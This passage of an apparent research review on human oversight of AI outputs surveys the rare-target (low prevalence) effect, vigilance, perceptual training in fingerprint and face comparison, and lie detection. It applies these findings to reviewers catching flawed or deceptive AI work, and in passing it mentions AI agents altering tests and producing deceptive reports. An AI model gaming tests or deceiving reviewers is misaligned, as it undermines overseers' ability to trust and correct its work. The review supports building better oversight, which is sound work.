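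In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with 224 people, about half of them forensic science students, and gave everyone feedback. Participants wrongly accepted 45 per cent of non-matching pairs as matches when half of all pairs were non-matching, and 70 per cent when a tenth were. The share of matching pairs they wrongly rejected fell from 29 to 13 per cent. These averages give a d′ of about 0.7 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so most of the change was in the criterion. The students told prints apart slightly better than the novices, but rarity affected them just as much. Only half of the students had studied fingerprints, for about five months on average, so the result is weak evidence about experienced examiners.

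Growns and colleagues add that examiners probably see more matching than non-matching pairs in casework. If so, the rate of wrong identifications in the 2025 black-box study, where four in five pairs did not match, could understate how often examiners make them in casework. However, examiners rarely learn whether they were right, and without that feedback the mix of pairs may have only a weak effect on their errors.

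Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. People's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare than when about half the trials had one. Sensitivity differed by 0.13 standard deviations, well within chance. The shift in criterion may be exaggerated, because shifts were larger in smaller studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. But the shift was so large that its direction is hardly in doubt.

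Feedback after every trial increased the shift by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In some categorization tasks without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people begin to count more doubtful items as targets. Overseers who seldom get feedback may therefore be less affected than laboratory participants. They could still miss more flaws when flaws are rare, however. Fleck and Mitroff's participants got no feedback and missed rare targets much more often than common ones, but they had been told how rare the targets would be.

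### Time on watch

Research on vigilance began with Mackworth's study of Royal Air Force radar operators in 1948. They watched a hand move round a dial and had to report occasional jumps. After 10 to 15 minutes they missed more jumps, and short breaks restored their performance. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports that sensitivity usually declines during such a watch, while people also grow more reluctant to report a signal. The prevalence effect, by contrast, is mainly a change in criterion, which is how readily people report a signal.

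Baggage screeners also have more time to look than people did in the vigilance studies that Speed and colleagues cite. In those studies, a signal lasted at most a second and a half, so someone distracted for a moment could miss it, while a bag stays on the screen until the screener moves it on. Results are mixed on whether performance falls over time when people inspect things at their own pace. Inspectors looking for weeds from the air got worse over several hours, but people testing metal for cracks for four hours did not.

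American airports limited screeners to 30 minutes at the X-ray machine, followed by about an hour on other duties. Speed and colleagues could not establish where the limit came from, and planned to have about 240 screeners work for two hours without a break to see whether and when their performance declined. Rotation could help most when an overseer watches an agent act in real time, because a suspicious command may scroll past, whereas a reviewer can reread finished code. Rotation also leaves flaws as rare as before, so it isn't an obvious solution to the prevalence effect.

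### A stricter criterion, early stopping or slips of the hand

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner first proposed early stopping, in which people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" spend less and less time on each picture, until they give up before finding the target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* offers some support, reporting that searchers look at fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare.

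Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many observers did see the target but had already pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 people to find tools among as many as 18 objects, and let half of them reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures containing a tool | Misses, no corrections | Misses, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Almost all the corrections were of misses, so slips clearly explain part of the effect in this task. But among people who could correct themselves, misses still rose from 4 to 10 per cent as tools became rarer. Fleck and Mitroff found no significant effect of prevalence in that group, though with only ten people in each group, an effect could easily have gone undetected. The results without corrections also fit a stricter criterion for reporting a tool. False alarms fell from 0.70 to 0.06 per cent as tools became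 rarer, and d′ works out at about 3.7 at all three prevalences, although that calculation rests on fewer than 20 false alarms.

Wolfe's group found that penalising hasty answers left miss rates high. Wolfe and Van Wert then put a target in 98 per cent of simulated bags. False alarms rose, but people did not give "target present" answers any faster, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). Haste alone can't explain that, but a shift in people's criterion for reporting a target can. Growns and colleagues say that letting people correct their answers has largely failed to help in later studies, so slips may matter mainly in fast, simple searches. Slips are plausible when a rater approves hundreds of short answers with one key, but much less so when someone spends ten minutes on a code change.

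Caruso and colleagues describe a model with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a searcher needs to call something a target and one for how long to search before giving up. Rarity could shift both. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured mind wandering in 60 people who searched for targets at 10 or 50 per cent prevalence, and attributed most of the misses to it.

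An overseer's false-alarm rate helps distinguish these causes. Suppose her hit rate falls from 80 to 36 per cent. If she has only become more reluctant to flag outputs, her false-alarm rate falls from 20 to 2 per cent. If she still reads 45 per cent of the outputs as carefully as before and approves the rest unread, it falls only to 9 per cent, and her d′ drops from 1.7 to 1.0. In the first case, her manager can ask her to flag more doubtful outputs, but this wouldn't help her catch flaws in outputs she hasn't read.

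### Testing at a realistic base rate

A test in which half the outputs are flawed measures sensitivity efficiently because it contains many flaws, but its hit rate poorly predicts performance at work, where flaws are rare. The overseer in the first table could catch 80 per cent of flaws on such a test and 36 per cent at work the following week with no loss of skill.

Tests of training have the same weakness. If half the exercises in a course contain flaws and the trainer gives the answers, overseers will finish the course expecting flaws. A test later that day will partly measure this expectation, which may fade once they return to reviewing outputs that are nearly all sound.

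Blind tests during ordinary work are more realistic, but planting flaws also makes them more common. If 1 per cent of ordinary outputs are flawed, and tests make up 5 per cent of the work with half of them flawed, then about 3.5 per cent of the outputs overseers see are flawed. Their hit rate could fall if the tests stopped.

Laboratory studies of rarity seldom make targets as rare as they are in real work. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined used prevalences of 2 to 5 per cent, whereas breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Caruso and colleagues found that larger drops in prevalence were associated with larger shifts in criterion.

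### What has been tried

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly, having two people search together and adding other targets that were common. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and they also raised false alarms. A looser criterion for reporting a target would produce both changes, even if people got no better at telling threats from harmless objects. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) divided each search into two smaller ones, but this did not help.

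Misleading feedback can also loosen the criterion. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people so ready to report cancer that the usual effect reversed. An employer that did this would deceive its reviewers about their own work, and they might stop believing the feedback.

Planted test items have a mixed record. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test images gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for choosing the mix of test items carefully. Its 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells in contests on a platform where people label medical images. They received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers.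 Among the rest, 20 per cent showed cancerous cells.

When 20 per cent of the feedback images were also cancerous, participants missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 per cent of the non-cancerous ones. Making half the feedback images cancerous reduced misses and increased false alarms, although the images without feedback had not changed. The prizes may be part of the reason, because participants who gave yes-or-no answers were ranked by their accuracy on the feedback images, and answering "no" when in doubt is less often correct when half of those images are cancerous.

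Extra reviewers help less if the rarity of flaws has made all of them reluctant to flag. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51 per cent of cancerous cells when 10 per cent of the images showed one. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. If three independent reviewers each miss 60 per cent of flaws, a majority vote misses 65 per cent. Sending an output back whenever any reviewer flags it would cut misses to 22 per cent, but if each reviewer flags 5 per cent of sound outputs, together they would send back 14 per cent of sound outputs.

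Epping and colleagues had more success with probabilities than with votes. They asked participants how likely each cell was to be cancerous, corrected each person's answers using the images with known answers, and averaged nine people's answers. The averages were still too low, since about three-quarters of the images with an average of roughly 30 to 40 per cent were cancerous. After the researchers corrected the averages too, the group missed about 9 per cent of cancerous cells, with about 3 per cent false alarms. An organisation could do the same with overseers' ratings of suspicion if it had enough outputs with known answers, without changing how overseers read the outputs.

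Training alone doesn't seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Growns and colleagues report that explicit warnings have largely failed, and in their own study, having people compare prints region by region did not help either. However, Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study of radiologists that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy, and suggest that people who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan are less prone to hasty errors. Training can still raise sensitivity, so that people using a strict criterion miss fewer flaws.

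### Rarity in the review of AI outputs

No published experiment appears to vary how rare flaws are among AI outputs and measure how many of them human reviewers miss. Epping and colleagues come close, but their participants labelled images for training an AI system and did not check a system's work. Nearly all the other evidence comes from pictures. Findings about spotting a gun in a bag, for example, may not apply to flaws in an argument, because a reader has to follow the argument before they can see the flaw.

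*Counting the Bandages* (October 2026) did vary the stated error rate, but with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI drafts against company accounts after being told how common errors were. Under the prompt's terms, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error. The model checked more as the stated rate rose, and nearly always checked either everything or nothing. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed one, and its misses came from not looking. The paper notes that these results are not direct evidence about people.

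Overseers also have to be willing to look for flaws. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Bastani and Cachon's conclusion that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate overseers as AI errors become less frequent. If 500 outputs are all sound, a reviewer who checks them carefully produces the same results as one who approves them unread. Planting flaws among the outputs would let an employer tell the two reviewers apart.

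## Perceptual learning: what practice teaches the eye

Most remedies for missing rare flaws only shift an overseer's criterion, whereas training is meant to raise her sensitivity. The main reason to expect training to do this is perceptual learning, the lasting improvement in perception that comes with practice. Kellman and colleagues attribute fingerprint experts' skill to it.

Perceptual learning differs from learning a rule. A birdwatcher can read that the willow tit has a distinct wing patch and the marsh tit does not, yet miss the patch on a bird she sees for only a second. After years of practice she may name the bird at once and be unable to say how she knew it. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) recounts that Britain set up training centres for aircraft spotters in 1940, when it feared invasion. Some enthusiasts could already identify planes very well but did not know how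 they had learned to, so the instructors developed their courses partly by trial and error.

Time on the job doesn't guarantee perceptual learning. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, cite a study in which passport officers did a task from their daily work, looking for a target person among faces selected by recognition software. The officers were wrong more than half the time and did no better than untrained people. Such officers rarely learn which of their decisions were mistakes.

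Inborn talent can also look like the result of practice. A few people, known as super-recognisers, are exceptionally good at recognising faces without any training. Professionals may therefore outperform novices because they know rules, have practised, or had a talent for the work before they chose it. Only an experiment that trains some people and not others can separate these explanations.

### What changes with practice

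Part of perceptual learning is learning which features matter. *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (Towler, Keshwa and colleagues, 2021) builds on a study of facial examiners, specialists who compare photographs of faces slowly and feature by feature. The examiners rated how similar 11 features looked in pairs of photographs, and the researchers calculated how well each rating predicted whether the two photographs showed the same person. Ears and facial marks, such as scars and freckles, predicted it best. Novices relied on the eyes and the shape of the face. They could see the ears, but they thought ears and facial marks were only moderately useful.

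Practice also makes people quicker at picking up the information. *Visual discrimination training increases the speed stimulus processing* reports that people who practised distinguishing kanji (characters used in Japanese writing) extracted information from them faster and began to do so sooner after a character appeared. They also improved on kanji they had not practised.

A third proposal is reweighting, in which people see the same things as before but give more weight to the informative ones. Suppose a code reviewer judges an agent's work by two signs, whether it altered any tests and how untidy the code looks. Judging by altered tests alone would give her a d′ of 1, while untidiness is unrelated to flaws. If she weights the two signs equally, and they vary equally and independently, the noise from untidiness lowers her d′ to 1/√2, or about 0.7. Learning to ignore untidiness raises it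 to 1 without any change in her eyesight or knowledge of code. By the same arithmetic, a course that draws her attention to an uninformative sign will make her worse.

### A minute's instruction in sexing chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks on the day they hatch, before spending money on feed. The visible difference is in a bead the size of a pinhead inside the chick's vent. Professional sexers classify about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed one who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region on 18 photographs. They saw that the bead was usually rounded in males and pointed or flat in females.

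They then showed the photographs to 36 students and academics. About half of them spent roughly a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent, while the others' accuracy fell from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals scored 72 per cent. The instructed novices also began to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

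The experiment doesn't show that a minute's training made novices as good as experts, though later writers often repeat this claim. The photographs came from a catalogue of rare and difficult types, and sexers normally handle a live chick, whose bead they can squeeze to make its shape clearer. Biederman and Shiffrar doubted that their trainees could match professionals at work. The novices also saw the same 18 pictures before and after the instructions, and the researchers had derived the rule from those pictures, so the experiment did not test whether the rule worked on new ones. The two groups came from different universities, so the assignment wasn't random.

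The experiment does show how much people can gain from knowing where to look. Horsey points out that farmers had kept poultry for thousands of years before anyone discovered this difference in the 1920s. He argues that exposure is not enough when nothing draws attention to the informative feature. Similarly, an overseer who reads thousands of AI outputs may learn little about a sign she has never thought to check.

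The rule covers the common cases, and practice seems to matter for the rest. The sexers said they had reached 95 per cent accuracy in two or three months but needed two to six years to reach their best, above 99 per cent. They spent much of that time learning rare types whose beads did not fit the simple description. They also got unusually good feedback. Experts checked the trainees' birds, and colleagues settled disagreements by cutting the chick open. One hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake.

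### Why practice often stays with the practised items

Laboratory studies have repeatedly found that perceptual learning is specific. People who practise judging the tilt of a pattern in one part of their visual field may be no better at judging it in another part, or at judging a different pattern. In *The Rapid Emergence of Stimulus Specific Perceptual Learning* (Hussain, McGraw and colleagues, 2012), people practised identifying a set of faces and came back the next day. Those who then saw new faces were less accurate than those who saw the same ones, and the difference was the same whether they had practised for 105 trials or 840. Specificity therefore doesn't require long practice, although *The time course of stimulus-specific perceptual learning* (Bennett, Hashemi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it can develop more slowly with other material.

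People who practise on a small, fixed set can improve by learning the quirks of its items. An overseer who repeatedly sees the same 20 summaries may learn that the one about ferry timetables has a wrong date. Her score rises, but she is no better at checking dates. *An investigation of far and near transfer* attributes the specificity found in earlier experiments to overly rigid training.

Varied examples should help because trainees can't use the quirks of one item to judge the next. Pairs of near-identical items should also help, because a trainee who sees an answer with and without a planted flaw can tell exactly what makes one version wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested a similar method for teaching people to sex chicks, using an album that would put rare types next to the types they resemble.

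Feedback lets trainees find out which features are informative, but the evidence that it improves face comparison is mixed. Carragher, Towler and colleagues (2022) report in *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training* that telling people after each pair whether they were right produced a small gain, and only among the weakest performers. White, Kemp and colleagues used this method in *Feedback training for facial image comparison*. Carragher and colleagues suggest that feedback leaves people to work out for themselves why a pair did or didn't match. Feedback is probably most useful when it also points to the feature that reveals the answer.

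Radiology training modules try to provide all these conditions at once. A trainee judges many different scans in quick succession and learns the answer to each straight away, whereas on a hospital ward she might wait weeks for a biopsy result or never hear it. The review *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* supports these modules partly with indirect evidence. Radiologists who specialise in one part of the body are more accurate there than general radiologists, perhaps because they see more relevant cases and get prompt feedback from other specialists. But specialists may also have chosen a field that suited them, so the comparison doesn't show how much a module would help.

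### Fingerprint experts, students and novices

Stevenage and Pitfield (2016, *Data from a fingerprint matching task*) had 12 fingerprint experts, 28 briefly trained students and 26 untrained students judge the same 72 pairs of prints. The training followed the experts' description of how they worked.

| | Matching pairs judged correctly | Non-matching pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 99.5% | 100% |
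| Trained students | 86% | 79% |
| Untrained students | 82% | 64% |

The trained students did better on both kinds of pair, so they weren't just more inclined to say "different". The averages imply a d′ of about 1.9 for them and 1.3 for the untrained students. But nobody tested the students before the training, so some of the difference may have already existed.

Fingerprint examiners also remember prints better than novices do. In the first experiment of *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* (Corbett, Tangen and colleagues, 2024), 44 examiners and 44 novices of similar age and education studied a crime-scene print for 30 seconds, then tried to find another print of the same finger among prints of all ten of that person's fingers. Examiners succeeded 76 per cent of the time and novices 41 per cent, where guessing would give 10 per cent. An examiner who remembers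 a print better can compare more candidates without looking back at it. The study doesn't show whether the examiners' better memory came from practice.

### Five and a half minutes on rare ridge features

*Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* (Growns, Towler and colleagues, 2022) tested a short lesson that directed trainees towards rare features, such as an isolated dot or a ridge that splits and rejoins, and away from common ones, such as a simple fork. Rare features are stronger evidence that two prints come from the same finger. If one finger in 20 has a particular feature in a particular place, finding it in both prints is 20 times as likely when they come from the same finger as when they come from different ones. If half of all fingers have the feature, it is only twice as likely.

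Participants judged one set of pairs before the lesson and different pairs afterwards, so they could not improve by remembering answers. In the first two experiments, controls took a lesson on resolving conflicts at work or at home instead.

| | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, trained novices | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Experiment 1, controls | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Experiment 2, fingerprint lesson | 0.80 | 1.00 |
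| Experiment 2, fingerprint and face lesson | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Experiment 2, controls | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 3, novices, fingerprint lesson | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Experiment 3, professional examiners, fingerprint lesson | 3.03 | 3.30 |

Experiment 1 had 99 participants. By the end, the trained novices were ahead of the controls by 0.73, but half of that lead, 0.37, had existed before the lesson. The controls' decline added 0.19, and the trained group's improvement added 0.17. Growns and colleagues correctly measure the effect as the difference between the two groups' changes, but a little over half of that difference comes from the controls getting worse.

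The published significance tests for the two changes also appear to be mislabelled, since their values match the gaps between the groups before and after the lesson. The other published figures imply a margin of error of about ±0.16 for the trained group's gain, so the gain is barely distinguishable from no change.

The trained group was better at comparing faces even before the lesson. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards the average on a retest, didn't create the effect, because it would have narrowed the gap between the groups and the gap widened. But the trained group may have contained more able or more diligent people, who kept concentrating through a 50-minute session while the others tired. The researchers had excluded 44 of 143 recruits for failing attention checks, and excluding people after random assignment can make groups less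 alike.

Part of the improvement in Experiment 1 came from a change of criterion, as trained novices became more willing to say "different". The group averages imply that they wrongly judged about 37 per cent of non-matching pairs to be matches before the lesson and 28 per cent after it. The change of criterion would have reduced the rate to about 31 per cent even with no gain in sensitivity.

Experiment 2 provides much better evidence. Its 348 participants were split into three groups that started at nearly the same level. Both trained groups gained about 0.2, while the control group did not change. The 95 per cent interval for the fingerprint lesson's advantage over the control lesson runs from 0.02 to 0.40, so the true effect could be about twice the estimate or close to zero. Some of the trained participants took part in an earlier round that had no controls, though the researchers found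 no sign that this affected the results.

In Experiment 3, 52 practising examiners with an average of 13 years' experience and 52 novices each took a fingerprint lesson and a face lesson, in random order, with a test of 30 fingerprint pairs after each. The examiners' d′ rose from 3.03 to 3.30 after the fingerprint lesson, but the novices did not improve. The experiment had no untrained group, but the examiners did not improve after the face lesson, which counts against the idea that they were just getting used to the test. Their gain came from recognising 4.3 percentage points more of the matching pairs. If half the pairs in each test matched, that is less than one extra pair per examiner, so a slightly easier set of pairs could also explain it.

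When Growns and colleagues pooled the novices from all three experiments, the evidence still favoured an improvement. Together, the experiments make a small gain likely for novices and possible for professionals. A gain of 0.2 would close less than a tenth of the gap between novices and examiners. Perceptual learning is lasting by definition, but every test took place in the same session as the lesson, so nobody knows whether the gain persists. A lesson this short may only redirect attention for an hour.

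### Professional courses in comparing faces

Police forces, passport offices and border agencies send staff on courses in comparing faces, and often treat attendance as proof of competence. Towler and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven such courses. All of them taught facial anatomy, told trainees to compare faces feature by feature, and included exercises with feedback. Only two mentioned how often people make mistakes, and only one cited research to support its methods.

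The researchers then tested four of the courses. Two were online and took about an hour. Sixty students took them while 30 others studied workplace safety, and neither course improved accuracy on any of three tests. The half-day course did not improve accuracy either among 204 staff of an Australian government agency, who had worked in the role for seven years on average. The results were 5 to 14 times more likely if the course had no effect than if it had one. The conclusion was the same when the analysis included only staff with no earlier training.

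The three-day course introduced 32 British police officers and civilian staff to the methods of facial examiners. They improved on a standard test with good photographs, reaching 93 per cent, and on one with upright and upside-down faces. But on images like those in their casework, such as a mugshot beside a blurred still from a security camera, they scored 72 per cent after the course, compared with 71 per cent for untrained students. The course also didn't make their ratings of individual facial features more informative. Towler and colleagues suggest that the poor images may not have contained the detail that trainees had learned to compare. If so, the trainees could rarely use their new skill in casework.

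### Six minutes on ears and facial marks

In their 2021 study, Towler and colleagues used a much shorter lesson to teach novices to rely on ears and facial marks. A second group took a lesson in the same format that recommended the mouth and face shape, with a graph whose labels the researchers had switched so that these looked like the best features. A third group studied conflict resolution.

Among 60 students, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.83 to 0.88 in the group that learned the right features and from 0.82 to 0.83 in the group that learned the wrong ones, while it fell from 0.87 to 0.85 among controls. Regression to the mean could have contributed to the first group's gain, since that group started below the controls. But the group that learned the wrong features started about as low and barely improved.

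The second experiment tested 121 people online with photographs from other sources. On good-quality photographs, accuracy rose from 81 to 86 per cent with the right features and fell from 81 to 74 per cent with the wrong ones. The gain occurred only on pairs showing different people, which correspond to flawed outputs. In a signal detection analysis, the gain came from greater sensitivity, not a change of criterion. When one photograph in each pair was of poor quality, overall accuracy did not reliably improve.

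Later studies have only partly confirmed the result. Carragher and colleagues gave the lesson to 46 people who had to match pairs of faces in which one face was masked. Their d′ rose from 1.32 to 1.56, while the d′ of 44 controls went from 1.39 to 1.35. But the researchers had chosen the area under the ROC curve in advance as their main measure, and the trained group's advantage on it could have been due to chance. Kramer (2023), in *Face matching and metacognition*, tested 220 people on unmasked faces and found no improvement. The trained group did better than the controls on d′ only because the controls fell from 1.23 to 1.03.

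Controls' performance declined in both Kramer's study and the first fingerprint experiment, which suggests that a relevant lesson may work partly by keeping people interested. In Carragher and colleagues' study, trained participants slowed from 4.5 to 5.7 seconds per pair, while controls sped up from 4.0 to 3.3 seconds. Extra effort can't be the whole explanation, because people who learned the wrong features became less accurate, even though their lesson was equally relevant and they believed in it.

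It is also uncertain which features people should be taught to look at. Megreya and Bindemann (2018), in *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, found that telling people to look at the eyebrows improved their accuracy and telling them to look at the ears reduced it. Carragher and colleagues could not reproduce these effects with different photographs. The most informative feature may depend on the set of images. If so, training based on one set will not always work on another. Overseers trained on one model's mistakes would face the same problem whenever a new model made different ones.

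### Feeling more accurate

Trainees can't tell whether a course has worked. After the half-day course, 93 per cent of trainees believed they had improved, compared with 31 per cent of the controls, although neither group had. In the online experiment with faces, 91 per cent of those who learned the right features thought the lesson had made them more accurate, and so did 86 per cent of those who learned the wrong ones. Yet the second group made more mistakes on good photographs than before the lesson.

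People may reason that the method they now have must be better than none. A lesson also gives them something to notice in every pair, so each decision feels better supported. Comparing two mouths carefully gives them a reason for their verdict, even when mouths are weak evidence of identity.

An organisation that judges its overseers' training by a feedback form would therefore approve a harmful course almost as readily as a good one. It has to test the overseers before and after the course, along with a similar group that did not take it. The comparison group matters because scores can change for other reasons, as they did in several of these experiments. Towler and colleagues also warn that ineffective courses could strengthen trainees' misplaced confidence.

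### What the more successful lessons had in common

Course length explains little, since six-minute lessons sometimes improved accuracy when half-day courses did not. Advice to compare faces feature by feature also doesn't seem to be enough, because all the professional courses gave it. The lessons that showed gains focused on a few features, and there was evidence that these features were informative and that novices neglected them. In the first fingerprint experiment, the lesson also covered faces but stressed features such as crooked noses and dimples, and it did not help people match faces. Growns and colleagues then added one slide about ears and facial marks in a pilot, and accuracy improved for faces too.

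The features also have to be visible in the material that people judge. Training people to compare ears does little when a photograph is blurred, and training them on rare ridge features should do little when a fingerprint has none. This kind of training can't help if no feature reliably separates flawed items from sound ones, as may be the case with lies.

These conclusions rest on comparisons between studies that differed in many other ways. The professional courses used working staff and some harder tests, while most of the short lessons used students or online volunteers who had never thought about the task. Novices may make easy gains that experienced staff have already made. The same few researchers ran most of the studies, including the unsuccessful ones, which makes it less likely that they reported only successes.

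To build an equivalent of the six-minute lesson for overseers, researchers would collect outputs with known flaws, measure which signs best separate them from sound outputs, find out which of those signs overseers ignore, and teach those. General advice to read critically and check every part resembles the professional courses that failed.

### Choosing people or training them

Towler and colleagues (2019) advise agencies to consider other ways of improving accuracy until they have training that works. Agencies could recruit people with a natural aptitude for the task, combine several people's judgements, or pair people with face-recognition software. Each of these has produced substantial gains in experiments.

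The second fingerprint experiment gives a rough idea of what selection could achieve. Before training, the novices' d′ averaged about 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. Some of that spread was chance, because each person judged only 40 pairs. After allowing for this, an employer who hired the best-scoring quarter would raise the average d′ by roughly 0.45, about twice the gain from the lesson. The employer would have to test four people for every one hired, but the test would take less than half an hour.

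Aptitude has to carry over from the test to the job, and to some extent it does. Kramer found a correlation of about 0.6 between people's scores on two different tests of face comparison. But people who are good at recognising when two photographs show the same person are not necessarily good at noticing when they show different people. By analogy, a test for overseers should separately score how well they detect flaws and how well they accept sound outputs. It should also cover several kinds of flaw, because someone who is good at spotting altered images may not be good at finding errors in code.

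Selection alone can't explain fingerprint examiners' skill. The professionals' average d′ of 3.0 was nearly five standard deviations above the novices' average, after allowing for luck in the novices' scores. Hardly anyone could start at that level, so years of training and practice must account for most of the examiners' lead. Facial examiners are much closer to the public, who have practised on faces since birth but almost never on fingerprints. In one comparison, facial examiners were 89 per cent accurate and novices 78 per cent, so talent could plausibly explain more of the difference.

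An employer can both select people for aptitude and train them, though the gains may not simply add up. The lesson on ears and facial marks seemed to help the weakest performers most, as did the feedback in White and colleagues' study. Regression to the mean produces the same pattern, so this evidence is weak. If the weakest performers do benefit most, a team chosen for aptitude has less to gain from a short lesson than an unselected team.

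## Cue validity: why training in lie detection gains so little

Ears help people tell faces apart, and rare ridge features help them tell fingerprints apart. Lies may offer no cue as good, because liars try to appear truthful. Psychologists have spent decades training people to catch liars, and their results are the closest precedent for training overseers to notice deception in AI outputs.

### The lens model

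The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model describes how people judge something they can't observe directly. For example, a doctor can't see whether a patient has cancer, so she infers it from symptoms. The model places cues between the hidden state and the judge, and these cues reflect the state imperfectly.

A cue's validity is its correlation with the hidden state, and its utilisation is its correlation with the judge's verdicts. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) gives the example of the number of details in a statement, which has a correlation of −0.20 with lying, since lies tend to contain fewer details, and −0.37 with being judged a lie. People are therefore right to treat fewer details as a sign of lying, but they rely on this cue more than its validity warrants.

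With several cues, the judge's accuracy is the product of three quantities:

accuracy = cue strength × matching × consistency

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the hidden state. Cue strength is how well the best weighting of the cues predicts that state. Matching is the correlation between that best prediction and the prediction implied by the judge's own weights. Consistency is how closely her verdicts follow her own weights, and it falls if she treats similar cases differently. The formula assumes that the part of the state the cues don't explain is unrelated to the part of the verdicts they don't explain.

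None of these quantities can exceed 1, so accuracy can never exceed cue strength. Suppose two overseers are equally bad at spotting deceptive reports, but for different reasons:

| Cause of failure | Cue strength | Matching | Consistency | Accuracy now | After a perfect course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cues | 0.25 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Wrongly used cues | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

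Training in reading cues can improve only matching and consistency, because it changes the judge but not the reports. The two overseers would get the same score on a test, yet training would quadruple one's accuracy and barely help the other. Raising cue strength requires better evidence, which someone has to obtain, for instance by asking questions or checking records.

### Weak cues or wrong cues

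*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special training or aids. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of lies and 61 per cent of truths. If we treat calling a statement a lie as flagging it, these averages give a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about 0.18, so people barely tell lies from truths and lean towards believing what they hear. By comparison, professional fingerprint examiners had a d′ of about 3 in the experiment on rare ridge features. Police officers and others who assess credibility for a living detect lies no better than anyone else.

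The popular explanation for poor lie detection is that people look for the wrong cues. In a survey of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars in 51 of them was that they avoid eye contact, which is not a valid sign of lying. If such beliefs were the main problem, teaching people the right cues should help a great deal.

Hartwig and Bond tested this explanation by comparing the cues that go with lying to the cues that go with being judged a liar. What people say they look for was a poor guide to what sways them. Eye contact correlated with being judged deceptive at only −0.15, whereas seeming competent correlated at −0.59. Across 57 cues, those more strongly associated with lying were also more strongly associated with being judged a liar (r = 0.59, or 0.72 in studies that measured both on the same speakers). But the cues were only weakly related to lying, with an average correlation,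 ignoring direction, of about 0.09, compared with 0.25 for their correlation with people's verdicts.

Hartwig and Bond then put average figures into the lens model:

0.21 = 0.36 (cue strength) × 0.93 (matching) × 0.63 (consistency)

If judges matched their use of cues perfectly to the cues' validity, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. In the research on other kinds of judgement that Hartwig and Bond cite for comparison, cue strength averaged 0.80 and accuracy 0.56. Lie detection is unusual mainly because its cues are weak.

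Hartwig and Bond calculated the matching figure from the other three numbers, which came from different sets of studies, so it is less certain than a direct measurement would be. If the unexplained parts of the state and the verdicts are slightly correlated, as they are in other fields, matching falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even if matching were 0.73, making it perfect would raise accuracy only to about 0.27.

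Consistency leaves more room for improvement. If judges applied their existing weights without variation, accuracy would rise to about 0.33. That is an upper limit, because some apparent inconsistency may come from judges using cues that researchers didn't measure. Still, a course might do more good by getting people to apply one sensible rule every time than by correcting their beliefs about liars.

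### What courses have achieved

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. Only 11 of the studies reported lies and truths separately. In those, training raised accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and on truths by 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

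A gain of 0.33 standard deviations is small in practice. Participants judged only about 20 statements on average, so chance alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The gain is therefore roughly 4 points, which would raise an average judge's accuracy from 54 to 58 per cent. Published studies reported larger gains (0.37) than unpublished ones (0.20).

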